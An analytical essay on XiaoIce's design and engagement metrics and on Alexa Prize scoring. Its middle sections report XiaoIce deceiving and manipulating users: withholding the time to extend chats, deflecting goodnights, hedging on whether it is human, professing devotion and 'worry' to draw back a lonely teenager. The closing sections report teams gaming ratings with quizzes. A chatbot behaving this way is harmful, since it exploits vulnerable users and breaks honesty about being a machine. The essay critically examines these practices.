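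Sometimes XiaoIce had no valid candidate because the database had no match, a model failed or ran out of time, or the message contained something improper. It then sent a reply that Microsoft's staff had written in advance. Zhou and colleagues advise against safe but bland replies such as "I don't know." They suggest replying "Hmmm, difficult to say. What do you think?" or offering to talk about something else. They say the topic manager was partly inspired by Panda Ichiro, a Japanese chatbot that told a related joke when it had no reasonable answer.

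The first of these fallback replies closely resembles "I don't understand, what do you mean?", the kind of response that Zhou and colleagues warn can inflate CPS. Both prompt the user to continue when the program has nothing to contribute. XiaoIce's version is friendlier but less candid, because "difficult to say" suggests that the program has considered the question when it may have timed out. XiaoIce used fallbacks only as a last resort, and using one made a change of topic more likely, which should have prevented long runs of them. Zhou and colleagues do not say how often users received one.

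### Replies from XiaoIce's own past

When Microsoft launched XiaoIce, the paired database held conversations between people. Global Voices' *Meet Xiaobing, the (Fun? Annoying? Creepy?) Chatbot Taking Over China's Weibo* (2014) reported 15 million pieces of online conversation. Microsoft later also stored XiaoIce's own exchanges with users, and by the time Zhou and colleagues described the system, 70% of its responses came from those exchanges.

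They do not examine how this reuse affected the conversations, so what follows is inference. Long sessions probably came to dominate the database without anyone choosing them. Suppose half of all sessions last 5 turns and the other half last 41, for an average of 23. Each turn adds one pair to the database, so the long sessions supply 41 of every 46 pairs, or 89%. A program that searches this database will mostly find replies it gave to talkative users. If those replies suit talkative people best, their sessions may grow longer and add even more pairs.

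Replies could also become more common through reuse alone. When XiaoIce repeats an old reply, the new exchange can enter the database as another pair, making later searches more likely to find that reply. A phrase could spread this way even if it had no effect on how long people talked. Whether this happened depends on how Microsoft treated duplicates, which Zhou and colleagues do not discuss. The neural network learned from the same database, so it could also have produced the repeated replies more often.

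Several parts of the system worked against such loops. Microsoft kept only pairs whose replies were empathetic and suited XiaoIce's character, and it removed personal information, spelling mistakes and inappropriate content. The ranker learned from human grades, and the lecture and news sentences came from outside XiaoIce's conversations. Some of the 70% may also have been things users had said to XiaoIce rather than XiaoIce's own earlier messages, since a stored exchange can pair XiaoIce's message with the user's answer.

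### What the A/B tests found

Zhou and colleagues report A/B tests for four components.

| Component | Duration of test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Topic manager | 1 month | CPS of Core Chat rose by 0.5 |
| Neural network and lecture or news sentences, added to the paired database | 2 weeks | CPS of Core Chat rose by 0.5 |
| Image Commenting | Not stated | CPS doubled in dialogues with images |
| Empathy module | 3 months | No significant change in CPS; active users on Weibo rose from 0.5 million to 5.1 million |

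The first two gains are small. Half a turn is about 2% of XiaoIce's overall average CPS of 23, and Zhou and colleagues do not give a separate CPS for Core Chat. With millions of users, even a half-turn difference could be very reliable, but readers cannot check this because Zhou and colleagues give no margins of error.

They attribute most of the gain from the extra candidates to better coverage, the number of different replies graded 1 or 2 that the system could find for a message. The neural network raised coverage by 20%, and the sentences from lectures and news raised it by 10%. XiaoIce could therefore offer a decent reply more often and with more variety, which can lengthen a conversation.

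This small gain also suggests that the graders' judgements were only loosely related to session length. In the pilot study, adding the neural network cut the share of replies graded 0 by about a third, from 35.0% to 23.1%. If those replies had been the main reason people left, sessions should have become about 50% longer. In the A/B test, sessions grew by only half a turn, even though the version tested also had the lecture and news sentences. People often stop chatting for reasons that better replies can do little about, such as a bus arriving or having to go to work. The test also lasted only two weeks, less than the period Microsoft typically used for expected CPS.

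The doubling for Image Commenting is far larger, but it applies only to dialogues with pictures. Zhou and colleagues do not describe how XiaoIce responded to pictures in the comparison group. If it could not respond sensibly, the result measures the value of having any skill for pictures at all. Users who enjoyed the comments may also have started sending pictures in sessions that would otherwise have contained only text, in which case the dialogues with pictures in the two groups would not be comparable.

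These tests cannot explain most of XiaoIce's rise from 5 turns to 23. The largest jump, from 7 to 19, came with the third generation, which introduced images and voice. Even if every session had contained a picture, a doubling would have raised the average only from 7 to 14. The neural network arrived with the fifth generation and the empathy module with the sixth, but CPS was already 23 by then and stayed there. The expanding database may have contributed, since Core Chat still relied on retrieved replies during the years of growth and a larger store of past messages makes a close match more likely. No published test isolates the database's effect.

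### The empathy module and the growth on Weibo

The number of active users on Weibo, a Chinese social network similar to Twitter, grew tenfold while CPS did not change significantly. Zhou and colleagues describe this as an A/B test that verified the effectiveness of the empathy module. That conclusion requires comparing users who had the module with users who did not, but they published only a starting number and a final number, with no figure for a comparison group.

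The module had an enormous effect if the number of users without it stayed at about half a million, but none if that number also grew tenfold. Growth on Weibo could have had other causes, such as publicity or Microsoft adding more users to the test as it went on. Earlier, in June 2014, Global Voices reported that XiaoIce had more than 400,000 followers on Weibo, within a month of its launch and after WeChat had blocked it. Followers are not the same as active users, but this shows how quickly interest on Weibo could grow for reasons unrelated to an empathy module.

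Because the network was public, the module could also have looked less effective than it was. If people joined after seeing an amusing reply in someone else's feed, some may have ended up in the group without the module, and the module would then have made both groups grow.

If Zhou and colleagues compared two random groups over the same three months, the unchanged CPS is good evidence that the module did not make sessions much longer. If they compared the start of the test with the end, it is weak evidence, because about 90% of the 5.1 million users were new by then. The module might have lengthened the sessions of earlier users while newcomers, who were still trying XiaoIce out, lowered the average.

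If the growth was real and the module caused it, a team that judged new features by CPS alone would have seen no benefit and might have dropped the most successful component in the table. Microsoft avoided this risk by tracking active users as well.

Zhou and colleagues also say that improvements to the empathy module helped raise XiaoIce's total from 500 million active users to 660 million. The effect is unlikely to have been large, because they date the module's release to July 2018, the same month as the count of 660 million. Before then, the module could have attracted users only through tests or earlier versions. The Weibo test added 4.6 million users, less than 3% of the increase.

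## What XiaoIce said to bored or departing users, and the limits on long sessions

Microsoft's two papers on XiaoIce reproduce a few long conversations in which a user lost interest or tried to leave. The developers picked them from more than a billion sessions (30 billion turns, at an average of about 23 per session) and translated them into English. The transcripts are therefore good evidence of what the developers considered good behaviour, but not of how often it occurred.

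### Putting off an answer

When a user asked for the time, XiaoIce held back the answer, so the user had to keep talking to get it. In their caption to the chat, Shum and colleagues wrote that XiaoIce did this to "extend the conversation". When a user asked about the weather, XiaoIce gave the forecast first and then added a remark, such as that the user could skip the moisturiser, or suggested an outing. A user who wanted only the forecast could read it and leave.

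Another user asked in his first session whether XiaoIce was human. It replied, "you'll know it after chatting with me more." He then asked whether it was an AI chatbot, and Zhou and colleagues translate the answer as "So what? I won't be indifferent to you." The Chinese is closer to "So what if I am?", which half admits that it is a chatbot. The rest puns on XiaoIce's name ("Little Ice") by promising not to be icy. People would have little reason to make that pun with each other, so the line probably came from Microsoft's staff or from XiaoIce's own earlier conversations. The first reply could have come from almost any chat between strangers.

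This user lost little, since he needed only one more question to get something like an answer. But in its first reply XiaoIce offered him a plain fact in exchange for more conversation, and the developers included that reply at the start of their paper in an example of a growing emotional bond.

### A song after "I am going to bed"

The published transcript of the salesman's conversation with XiaoIce about the singer Ashin has 19 turns, nine of them after he said he was going to bed. At turn 9, XiaoIce told him that a good sleep would help him relax, and at turn 10 he said he was going to bed. XiaoIce replied "Go ahead" and added that it would be seeing its idol in a dream. He asked about the idol, and at turn 13 XiaoIce named one of Ashin's songs and then offered to send it. He listened, liked it and asked about concerts, and XiaoIce offered to remind him to buy tickets.

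Zhou and colleagues present the song as an example of what the topic manager does. They say XiaoIce changed the subject because the user did not know Ashin and was about to end the conversation. They cite his message "Ah! Boring" and another saying he was going to bed as signs of this.

The transcript does not fit this account very well. The word translated as "boring", 郁闷, normally means feeling low. XiaoIce asked what was wrong, and the man said he was only being cute. He announced his bedtime right after XiaoIce had recommended sleep, so he may have been taking its advice. If the topic manager reacted to either message, it did so late, after the man had kept the conversation going himself by asking about the idol.

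It is therefore doubtful that the program detected that the user was leaving and acted to keep him talking. The developers' intention is much clearer, because they chose a conversation in which a man said he was going to bed and then stayed for nine more turns as an example of the topic manager succeeding.

Such successes could matter even if they were uncommon. The topic manager raised the CPS of Core Chat by 0.5 in an A/B test. If each rescued conversation gained nine turns, one rescue in every 18 sessions would account for the whole increase.

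### Replies to goodnight

The published conversations contain nine points at which a user took leave, counting an immediate exchange of goodbyes as one.

| User | How the user took leave | XiaoIce's reply | Further turns shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salesman | Said he was going to bed | "Go ahead", with a remark about its idol | 9 |
| User trading insults with XiaoIce | Returned its good night | "Sleep tight", then a question about controlling dreams | 19 |
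| Same user | Announced they were going to sleep | "It's too cold to sleep" | 15 |
| Woman tired from waiting for a late train | Said good night in her first message | "But I am not sleepy yet" | 33 |
| Same woman | Agreed to go to bed and said bye | A string of byes | 30 |
| Same woman | Said good night, "seriously" | A joke that it was nearly time for good morning | 27 |
| Same woman | Wondered if it was time for bed | A question about something she had just said | 20 |
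| Same woman | Said that was all for today | "Sure. Sleep tight" | 1 |
| Man who talked to XiaoIce almost daily | Said good night | "Good night" | 0 |

Three of the nine replies only returned the farewell. Two accepted it but added something the user could answer. The other four objected, joked or asked a question.

These proportions cannot be applied to XiaoIce's conversations in general, because the developers wanted examples of long conversations. When a user says goodnight early in a long conversation, the conversation must have continued afterward. Millions of other sessions may have ended at the first goodnight, but short ones would not have been selected.

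XiaoIce also urged people to sleep, including the salesman and the user who was trading insults. The woman with the late train received both kinds of reply in quick succession. When she first said goodnight, XiaoIce replied that it wasn't sleepy. She wrote that she wasn't either, and XiaoIce then proposed that they both go to bed. They said goodbye. The conversation could have ended there, after four turns, but she wrote again to say she was glad of XiaoIce's company even though she knew it was a bot.

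If XiaoIce had a plan for keeping her in the chat, it probably would not have reversed itself after one turn. It retrieved most of its replies from old conversations and picked at random among those that scored well enough. People who text each other at night often say that they can't sleep, so a search for replies to "good night" would find plenty of such messages. Other lines in these chats also look like chance matches. The joke about good morning came not long after midnight, in a 31-minute conversation that Shum and colleagues date to 00:30 on 13 July 2016. When the user trading insults asked what the point of living was if even XiaoIce found love out of reach, the reply began, "It's not a matter of like or not."

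The CPS goal could still matter even if replies were retrieved by chance. The people who graded replies to train the ranker gave the lowest grade to those likely to end a conversation and the highest to those likely to keep it going. If "good night" and "I'm not sleepy" were both candidates, the ranker probably favoured the second. XiaoIce could therefore have learned to resist goodbyes without anyone at Microsoft writing a rule for it. This is an inference from how the ranker worked, and nobody has published the scores needed to test it.

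The developers' comments on the late-train conversation suggest that they saw nothing wrong with such replies. Shum and colleagues note that it was after midnight and that the user had said she was tired. They praise XiaoIce for asking further questions about her mood "instead of ending the chat". They say she felt much better at the end, and she did compliment XiaoIce warmly. Zhou and colleagues say that the conversation helped her recover from a recent break-up, but in the lines they print, she says only that she wants a boyfriend who understands her. Neither paper reports what she thought of the conversation the next morning.

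### The character and its affection

Microsoft based XiaoIce's character on its best-behaved users. According to Zhou and colleagues, the developers collected the conversations of millions of people and labelled each person as "desired" or not, depending on whether they swore, bullied or made inappropriate requests. Most of the desired users were young women, so the developers made XiaoIce an 18-year-old girl (19 in Shum and colleagues' account) who was reliable, sympathetic, affectionate and funny. However, knowing which users are polite does not show whom other users would like to talk to. By 2020, according to the product's chief executive, three-quarters of XiaoIce's Chinese users were male.

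XiaoIce often expressed affection for the user. When the man who talked to it almost daily remarked that it always answered within seconds, it told him, "For you, I'd like to do everything." The reply presented a speed common to all chatbots as a sign of devotion. He said he had never had such a feeling before, and XiaoIce replied that it could start now. It also told the salesman that the song was "specially for you".

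XiaoIce also claimed experiences that mirrored the user's. When the first man said a woman had turned him down, XiaoIce replied that it had been turned down that day too. A friend might naturally say this, and the reply probably came from a conversation in which a person had said it truthfully.

XiaoIce was not consistently affectionate. When the user who had been trading insults eventually wrote, "I think I am falling in love with you," XiaoIce replied that it would not tell anyone they had asked. A program built to encourage romance at every opportunity would have encouraged the user, so this reply too looks like a loose match from the database.

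XiaoIce's developers deliberately designed some features around emotion. One skill, "Comforting Me For 33 Days", started when XiaoIce detected extremely negative feelings in a message. It used the same engine as ordinary chat, with its own database of replies. Zhou and colleagues say it had started in more than 50 million sessions, or roughly one in 26. They call it one of the most popular skills, but they do not say what happened over the 33 days or whether people felt better afterwards. A bedtime skill counted sheep with users, and the developers describe it as "an intimate midnight companion" for thousands of people.

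Both skills met real needs, and both gave people a reason to open XiaoIce when they felt worst. That may have been a considerable comfort to a lonely person with nobody else awake. But a habit that made it harder to sleep or to call a friend could also have made the skills popular, and Zhou and colleagues report no measure of users' sleep, loneliness or dependence.

### The longest sessions and the 30-minute limit

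Microsoft published the longest text conversation it had found in each of three countries.

| Country | Duration | Turns | Average time per turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 29 hours 33 minutes | 7,151 | 15 seconds |
| Japan | 17 hours 7 minutes | 2,418 | 25 seconds |
| United States | 23 hours 43 minutes | 2,791 | 31 seconds |

The longest voice conversation, in China, lasted 6 hours 3 minutes and ranged over 53 topics.

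The pace of the Chinese text record leaves little room for rest, since eight hours of sleep would have meant a turn every 11 seconds for the remaining time. Zhou and colleagues say they checked with the users behind these records that no second bot was involved, but they do not report why anyone talked for so long. The same figures could have come from someone trying to set a record, a group of friends sharing a phone, or a person in serious distress.

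Both papers treat the records as a success. Shum and colleagues say that XiaoIce's high CPS and long sessions show its value to users "in their daily lives", though a conversation of more than 29 hours is hardly ordinary daily use. Zhou and colleagues offer the records as evidence of long-term relationships, but a user returning after six months would be better evidence of that than a single session of any length.

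In the same passage, Zhou and colleagues explain that the 30-minute timeout was meant to make people in exceptionally long conversations take small breaks. Later in the paper, they write that the system "may force the user to take a break" if it detects that a conversation has gone on for too long. This limit is less definite, since it depends on a judgement about the individual user rather than a fixed timer.

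The limit cannot have applied to the record sessions. The late-train conversation of July 2016 lasted 31 minutes, so Microsoft either had no strict limit then or let sessions run slightly over. The six-hour voice conversation probably took place after August 2017, when XiaoIce's fifth generation introduced two-way voice. Microsoft therefore either introduced the limit within roughly a year of writing about it or exempted voice calls.

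The limit should have prevented any later text conversation from breaking the old records. The three text records are the same in both papers, but this is weak evidence that the limit worked, because the papers appeared within a year of each other and records this long would rarely be broken anyway. Zhou and colleagues do not say when the limit began, how many sessions it ended, or whether people came straight back, so there is no direct evidence that it ever interrupted anyone.

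A half-hour limit would have had little effect on ordinary use. At the pace of the late-train conversation, 30 minutes is enough for about 33 turns, well above the average session. Someone who wanted to talk for an hour and a half could do so in three sessions with two short breaks, and their 99 turns would count towards CPS as three sessions of 33. In principle, the limit would therefore lower CPS, because it capped the sessions that raised the average most. CPS was still 23 in July 2018, perhaps because the limit affected few people, because Microsoft counted resumed sessions as one, or because the limit was not yet running.

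### Suggesting sleep at 2 a.m.

The other safeguard against long sessions depended on the time of day. Zhou and colleagues say that if a user tries at 2 a.m. to start something that could last for hours, XiaoIce "can suggest" going to bed and opening the app again in the morning. They do not say whether it did so routinely.

Such a rule is easy to apply to a skill with a known length, such as a long story. It is harder to apply to an open conversation, like the one the woman with the late train began by saying good night, because nobody knows at the first message whether it will last two minutes or two hours.

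Li Di, who led XiaoIce's development and later its company, told the journalist Chen (2021) that use peaked between 11 p.m. and 1 a.m. A rule that began at 2 a.m. would have missed the busiest part of the night. Li did not seem troubled by late use, since in his view talking to XiaoIce always beat "lying in bed staring at the ceiling". That may be true for someone who would be awake anyway, but a person's chat history cannot show whether the chatting kept them awake.

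This safeguard conflicts least with Microsoft's goals. A user who takes the advice gives up one late session, and the advice includes an invitation to return the next day. Microsoft wanted people to keep using XiaoIce for years, so it had good reason not to exhaust them.

### Whether users knew they were talking to a machine

Zhou and colleagues write that developers "should never confuse users about whether they are talking to a machine". They also cite Apple's rules for its assistant Siri, including one that an artificial being should not claim to be human, "nor through omission allow the user to believe that it is one".

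XiaoIce's reply to the man who asked if it was human breaks that rule. The program had the information, since its stored profile listed its age as 18 and its occupation as AI chatbot. In other published conversations it was more open, calling itself "an AI with attitude" and saying that it had no parents and would have no children. What users learned seems to have depended on which candidate reply the ranker selected, as with its replies to goodnights.

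XiaoIce's own leaders said that users often confused it with a person. A Microsoft executive who oversaw it wrote in Nautilus' *Your Next New Best Friend Might Be a Robot* that many people did not realise for the first 10 minutes that it was not human, and he offered this as proof of how human it was. Six years later Li told Chen that the company often saw users who suspected a real person was writing the replies.

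One of them was Laura, a 20-year-old student whom Chen interviewed. She had fallen in love with XiaoIce, by then available as a virtual boyfriend, and took months to accept that nobody was on the other end. She complained that it changed the subject whenever she mentioned her feelings or suggested meeting. XiaoIce's topic manager was designed to change the subject, which in this case would have kept her talking and delayed her finding out that nobody was there. It is unknown whether the topic manager was responsible, because the company had rebuilt much of the product by 2021.

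Requiring XiaoIce to say clearly that it was a chatbot would have shortened some conversations, because users hoping to meet someone would have lost interest. It would have changed little for the many users who already knew and stayed. Microsoft could easily have tested a short notice at the start of each session, but neither paper mentions such a test.

### Attachment and dependence

Zhou and colleagues blame the risk of addiction on XiaoIce's "perfect" personality, which no human could match and might give people unrealistic expectations. Their remedy is to tell users what XiaoIce is and can do, and to have it use its group skills to help users meet other people. They insist that it can never replace a human companion.

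The remedy is weak because it treats dependence mainly as a misunderstanding. The woman with the late train had no such misunderstanding, yet she said she would be back whenever she could not sleep. Zhou and colleagues also ask whether a user should stay in control if she is cutting herself off from everyone else to talk only to XiaoIce. They answer that the system may step in when it detects a risk of harm. But they describe no way to detect isolation, and chat logs would not record how often a user saw friends.

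Most of what is known about attached users comes from interviews. The New York Times' *For Sympathetic Ear, More Chinese Turn to Smartphone Program* (2015) reported that people often turned to XiaoIce when they were heartbroken. Digital Trends' *Microsoft's so-called 'girlfriend' chatbot woos Chinese users* repeats the Times figure of more than 60 contacts a month per user. Microsoft's published totals imply an average of about 13 sessions per user over almost four years. If the 60 contacts were sessions, the figure applies to a small group of very frequent users.

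Sixth Tone's *The AI Girlfriend Seducing China's Lonely Men*, a feature from late 2020, gives the fullest account of people who relied on XiaoIce for company. Ming Xuan (a pseudonym), a young man with a disability, said that he had written to XiaoIce when he was close to suicide and that its promise always to be there had stopped him. Two years later he called it his girlfriend, though he still hoped to meet a woman. Another man, who called himself Orbiter, said that nobody else talked to him. Liu Taolei started using XiaoIce at 16 and had long conversations with it night after night. Once, when he didn't write as usual, it asked him to get in touch and said, "I'm very worried."

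The last detail differs from anything in the published transcripts because XiaoIce messaged the user first. Such a message starts a new session, so it doesn't directly affect the length of the previous one. But it brings back a user who might have been drifting away, and a lonely teenager could find the claim of worry hard to ignore. Liu recalled it with pleasure, as proof that somebody cared.

Some people in these interviews became deeply attached to XiaoIce, and at least one believes he owes it his life. The interviews don't show how common either experience was, because journalists look for striking cases rather than contented occasional users. They also don't separate cause from effect. Orbiter may have relied on XiaoIce because nobody talked to him, or he may have stopped looking for company once he had XiaoIce.

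Academic work also has a selection problem. In *Social Chatbot* (2023), Ali, Zhang and colleagues sought data from young people because they expected this group to be anxious more often and so to use XiaoIce frequently. This is a sensible way to study how attachment forms in heavy users, but it can't show what share of XiaoIce's hundreds of millions of users became dependent. That would take a random sample of users. Separating cause from effect would also require following them for several months or running an experiment that limited some people's use. Microsoft was unusually well placed to run such an experiment because it already assigned users at random to different versions of XiaoIce.

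### After the spin-off

In July 2020 Microsoft turned XiaoIce into an independent company of the same name, with Li as chief executive. It raised hundreds of millions of yuan that November. Chen reports that by August 2021 investors valued it at over a billion dollars. Li still said that the average conversation lasted 23 exchanges, longer than conversations between people.

WeChat and QQ repeatedly cut off XiaoIce's access to its users. The World of Chinese's *Love Bytes* (2021) recounts that WeChat halted XiaoIce three days after its 2014 launch, citing data privacy. QQ removed it in 2017 and later let it return, and WeChat removed it again in 2019. Sixth Tone links the later trouble to sexual and political conversations that Chinese regulators considered unacceptable. In one, XiaoIce told a user that its Chinese dream was to move to the United States.

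The company responded with what Li called "an enormous filter system", which blocked sensitive subjects and, he admitted, made the bot "dumber". This limit clearly did take effect, because users noticed and protested. Ming gave Sixth Tone a long list of complaints from a fan group. Some members felt that the company had used them to train the program and was now taking it away. Their distress also shows that attachment carries a risk unrelated to session length, because the company could change or withdraw the companion at any time.

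The filter also screened for signs of depression and suicidal thoughts. Li said XiaoIce would send supportive messages for several days to someone who had been through a break-up, and tried to steer people towards happier subjects before they reached a crisis. In the interviews with Sixth Tone and Chen, he described no limit on how long or how late users could talk, and the only interventions he mentioned were further messages from XiaoIce.

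Meanwhile, in August 2020, the company introduced virtual partners whose name, sex, appearance and personality users could choose. Users earned points by interacting, and according to Chen, these unlocked features such as a virtual holiday with the partner. Fans traded advice on how to reach the highest "intimacy" level, three hearts. Under Microsoft, people who kept chatting got only more conversation, so XiaoIce's replies had to be good enough to hold them. The new rewards could give users a reason to send another message even when the replies bored them.

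Li told Sixth Tone that the virtual partners were only a "rebound", a support for people still looking for a human partner. If so, users who found one would eventually leave, and the company would have to count their departure as a success. Neither CPS nor the number of active users measured this kind of success, and the points users accumulated with every exchange gave them one more thing to lose by leaving.

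## How the Alexa Prize scored its socialbots

Microsoft measured XiaoIce by how long people talked to it and how many people used it. Amazon also wanted long conversations, but it asked people to grade them. It held five rounds of the Alexa Prize, with finals in 2017, 2018, 2020, 2021 and 2023, and used the same basic procedure in each.

### From "Alexa, let's chat" to a rating

In the first four rounds, a conversation began when someone said "Alexa, let's chat" to an Alexa device. *Advancing Open Domain Dialog* (Johnston, Flagg and colleagues, 2023) gives the phrase for the fifth round as "Alexa, open Alexa Prize". Alexa then played a short message. According to *Conversational AI*, the message at the public launch in May 2017 explained that universities were building the socialbots and told users to say "stop" when they had finished.

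Amazon's software picked a socialbot at random and connected the user to it. The bot introduced itself only as an Alexa Prize socialbot, because Amazon wanted unbiased ratings. In the early weeks of 2017 Amazon sent more users to the higher-rated bots, which spared many people the worst conversations. It gave every bot the same traffic once the semifinals began.

When the user chose to leave, Alexa asked, "How do you feel about speaking with this socialbot again?" and the user answered aloud with a number from 1 to 5. So many people gave answers like "three and a half" that Amazon began to accept fractions. Users could also leave a spoken comment for the team.

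Taken literally, the rating question is about the next conversation, so the answers would give some indication of whether users wanted to come back, which turn counts don't measure. Someone who enjoyed ten minutes of film trivia may not want to do it again. However, Amazon's *SocialBot Grand Challenge Rules* for the 2022–23 round describe the rating as the user's satisfaction with the conversation.

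### Choosing the finalists

In 2017 the two socialbots with the highest average user ratings qualified for the finals. Amazon chose a third after more than a thousand of its employees had talked to the bots and senior scientists had read the teams' papers. In 2018 two finalists again qualified on ratings and Amazon chose the third. In 2020 three teams qualified on ratings and Amazon added two "wildcards". Amazon's *Announcing the Alexa Prize SGC3 Finalist Teams* lists user ratings, the range and depth of topics, and the accuracy of the responses among the criteria for choosing the wildcards.

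In 2023 two teams qualified for the finals on their average ratings from the last 14 days of the semifinals, and Amazon could add up to three more. Average session length was the tiebreaker, but averages of many ratings are rarely equal, so length had almost no direct effect on who qualified.

In 2021 a wildcard finalist, Czech Technical University's Alquist, won the competition. The three teams with the highest user ratings were Emory, Stanford and the University of California, Santa Cruz, according to *Amazon Unveils Alexa Prize Socialbot Grand Challenge Finalists*. Either the judges and the public preferred different bots, or Alquist improved in the month between the semifinals and the finals.

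### The finals and the million-dollar test

For the finals, Amazon recruited people to take the place of ordinary users. In the procedure that Khatri and colleagues described in 2018, one person, the interactor, talked to a socialbot while three judges listened. Each judge independently signalled when the conversation had stopped being coherent and engaging. The conversation ended once two of the three had signalled, and the judges then rated it from 1 to 5. Several interactors each held several conversations with every bot.

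Under this rule, a conversation ends when the second of the three judges wants to stop. If the judges would give up after 6, 9 and 15 minutes, the conversation lasts 9 minutes. A single very strict or very generous judge therefore cannot shorten or prolong it alone. Stalling would gain a bot time only if at least two judges found it engaging.

For 2023, Amazon left the stopping procedure out of the published rules and promised to explain it to the finalists. The judges did not know which bot they were hearing, and they rated qualities such as relevance, coherence and interest. Their average formed the composite score. Amazon could also include the users' average from the semifinals and the ratings of an online audience, each with the weight of a single judge. With three judges and the users' average, for example:

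composite score = (3 × judges' average + users' average) / 4

The team with the highest composite score won first prize, whatever the length of its conversations. The average duration mattered only in a tie.

Length counted fully only towards the grand prize, a research grant of $1 million for the winning team's university. To earn it in 2023, the first-place socialbot had to meet two conditions:

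- a composite score of at least 4.0
- at least two-thirds of its conversations with the interactors lasting at least 20 minutes

Amazon's reports on the 2018, 2020 and 2021 rounds state the goal more loosely, as conversing "coherently and engagingly" for 20 minutes and earning a rating of 4 or more. The 2023 conditions contain no separate test of coherence or engagement. These qualities affected the result through the judges' ratings and, if Amazon still ended conversations as it had in 2018, through the judges' decisions to stop.

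If users gave a bot 3.6, three judges would have to average 4.13 to bring the composite to 4.0. Amazon could also exclude the users' rating. The overview in the same rules misleadingly calls the target a "user rating", although the judges' scores counted for most of the composite.

### The winners and ordinary use

The table shows the winners' results in the finals and the figures from ordinary Alexa users late in each round. The user figures for 2017 and 2018 cover several bots together, while those for later years are the best any one bot achieved.

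| Year | Winner | Score in finals | Average duration in finals | Users' average rating | Users' 90th-percentile duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Sounding Board (University of Washington) | 3.17 | 10:22 | 3.45 | 8:08 |
| 2018 | Gunrock (University of California, Davis) | 3.1 | 9:59 | 3.61 | 10:00 or more |
| 2020 | Emora (Emory University) | 3.81 | – | 3.71 | 14:19 |
| 2021 | Alquist (Czech Technical University) | 3.28 | 14:14 | 3.56 | 12:07 |
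| 2023 | GauchoChat (University of California, Santa Barbara) | – | – | 3.50 | 9:08 |

Emora's conversation duration and GauchoChat's results in the finals are hard to find. Johnston and colleagues discuss the 2023 socialbots' performance only in terms of user ratings and conversation durations.

Emora's 3.81 almost certainly came from the judges, although Emory University's *Emory team makes finals in Amazon's Alexa Prize for artificial intelligence* (2021) calls it a user rating. Emory NLP's *Alexa Prize Winner 2020* (2020) gives 3.17 for Stanford, in second place, and 3.14 for Czech Technical University, in third. These almost certainly came from the judges too, because they are lower than the user ratings reported elsewhere. Stanford's own paper, *Neural Generation Meets Real People*, reports that users had given its bot 3.6 by the time it reached the finals. *Further Advances in Open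 Domain Dialog Systems in the Third Alexa Prize*, by Gabriel, Liu and colleagues, reports that all five finalists averaged between 3.56 and 3.73 over a week in June 2020.

Ordinary conversations were much shorter than those in the finals. Near the end of the 2018 semifinals, half ended within 2 minutes 8 seconds. In 2020, the Stanford bot's median conversation lasted 2 minutes 16 seconds, though a tenth lasted more than 12 minutes.

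Conversations in the finals lasted longer mainly because different people decided when to stop. Interactors in the finals had come to hold a conversation and kept going until the judges had heard enough. Users at home could leave because they had something else to do, because the bot misheard a name, or because they had only wanted to see what "let's chat" did. Some had started the conversation by accident. The finals also excluded the weaker socialbots, while the 2018 median covers all eight.

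Amazon therefore used the 90th percentile as a guide to how long a dedicated partner would stay, and the table gives this some support. In 2017 and 2021, the winner's conversations in the finals averaged about two minutes longer than the 90th percentile among users. In 2018 the two were probably close, since Amazon (2018) reports that more than 10% of users' conversations lasted at least 10 minutes. So an average conversation in the finals was about as long as an unusually long one among users. The comparison is rough because the figures for users do not always come from the winning bot.

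### Longer conversations and lower scores

Conversations in the finals were longer, but in the three rounds before 2023 that Emora did not win, the judges rated the winner lower than the public rated the leading bots. Stanford's drop from 3.6 with the public to 3.17 with the judges is the clearest example because both scores are for the same bot.

The people Amazon asked to judge the bots seem to have been stricter in general than the public. In 2017, Amazon employees talked to randomly assigned bots, as the public did, and their ratings averaged 20% lower. They had to rate how coherent and engaging the conversation was, which may have made them notice faults that a casual user would ignore. They still ranked the 15 bots in nearly the same order as the public, with a correlation of 0.93, where 1 would mean perfect agreement.

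Agreement about individual conversations was far weaker. In *Further Advances in Open Domain Dialog Systems in the Fourth Alexa Prize*, Hu, Liu and colleagues had outside annotators rate 930 conversations that users had already rated.

| Rating | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 140 | 155 | 168 | 156 | 311 | 3.37 |
| Annotators | 73 | 258 | 368 | 204 | 27 | 2.84 |

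The correlation between users' and annotators' ratings was only 0.207. A third of the users gave a 5, compared with 3% of the annotators, and users also gave almost twice as many 1s as annotators did.

The two correlations can both be right. One person's rating depends on their mood, their expectations and how they use the scale, but these effects largely cancel out when averaged over thousands of people. User ratings could therefore rank socialbots fairly well while revealing little about whether any particular conversation was good. A model trained on individual ratings would be learning from very noisy data.

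The annotators gave only a quarter of the conversations a 4 or a 5. Judges with similar standards would have to hear far better conversations for their average to reach the target of 4.0.

### What the scoring rewarded

Alexa asked users for a rating only after they had decided to leave, and they did not have to answer. Johnston and colleagues report that a new feedback feature for devices with screens increased the number of ratings in 2023, so some users had evidently been leaving without giving one.

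Missing ratings can distort the average. Suppose 500 users would rate their conversations 4 and another 500 would rate theirs 2, for a true average of 3.0. If 60% of the first group and 20% of the second respond, Amazon receives 300 fours and 100 twos, which average 3.5. The average could also be too low if annoyed users were more likely to respond. Comparisons between bots remain fair as long as the same kinds of people skip the rating for each, but a fixed target such as 4.0 becomes easier or harder to reach depending on who responds.

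In 2023 Amazon added a comparison that included only users who had rated both of two socialbots, and counted how many preferred each. Comparing each person's ratings only with their own removes the effect of generous and strict raters, which can distort averages. If the bots were equally good, about half of the users should prefer each one, and the chance that at least 60 out of 100 would prefer a given bot is about 3%. The method still depends on people who came back and gave more than one rating.

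Each rating counted equally, whether the conversation had lasted two minutes or twenty. A team that wanted to reach the finals therefore had more to gain from improving many short conversations than from extending a few long ones. Outside the finals, the duration measure included every minute of a conversation, regardless of how much the user had enjoyed it.

In 2017 some teams found they could raise both conversation length and ratings by adding games and quizzes. Khatri and colleagues describe two resulting spikes in the average number of turns, one at the end of the semifinals, just before ratings decided who advanced, and another in late September. Each time, Amazon told the teams to remove the games and quizzes, and in 2018 it banned these features. Under the 2023 rules, Amazon could restrict runs of jokes or quiz questions, disregard the resulting ratings, or disqualify a team.

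Users may well have enjoyed the quizzes, but Amazon objected that they did little for research into open conversation. Neither duration nor ratings measured this. Using two measures guards against tricks that raise one while lowering the other, but quizzes raised both, so Amazon had to ban quizzes explicitly.

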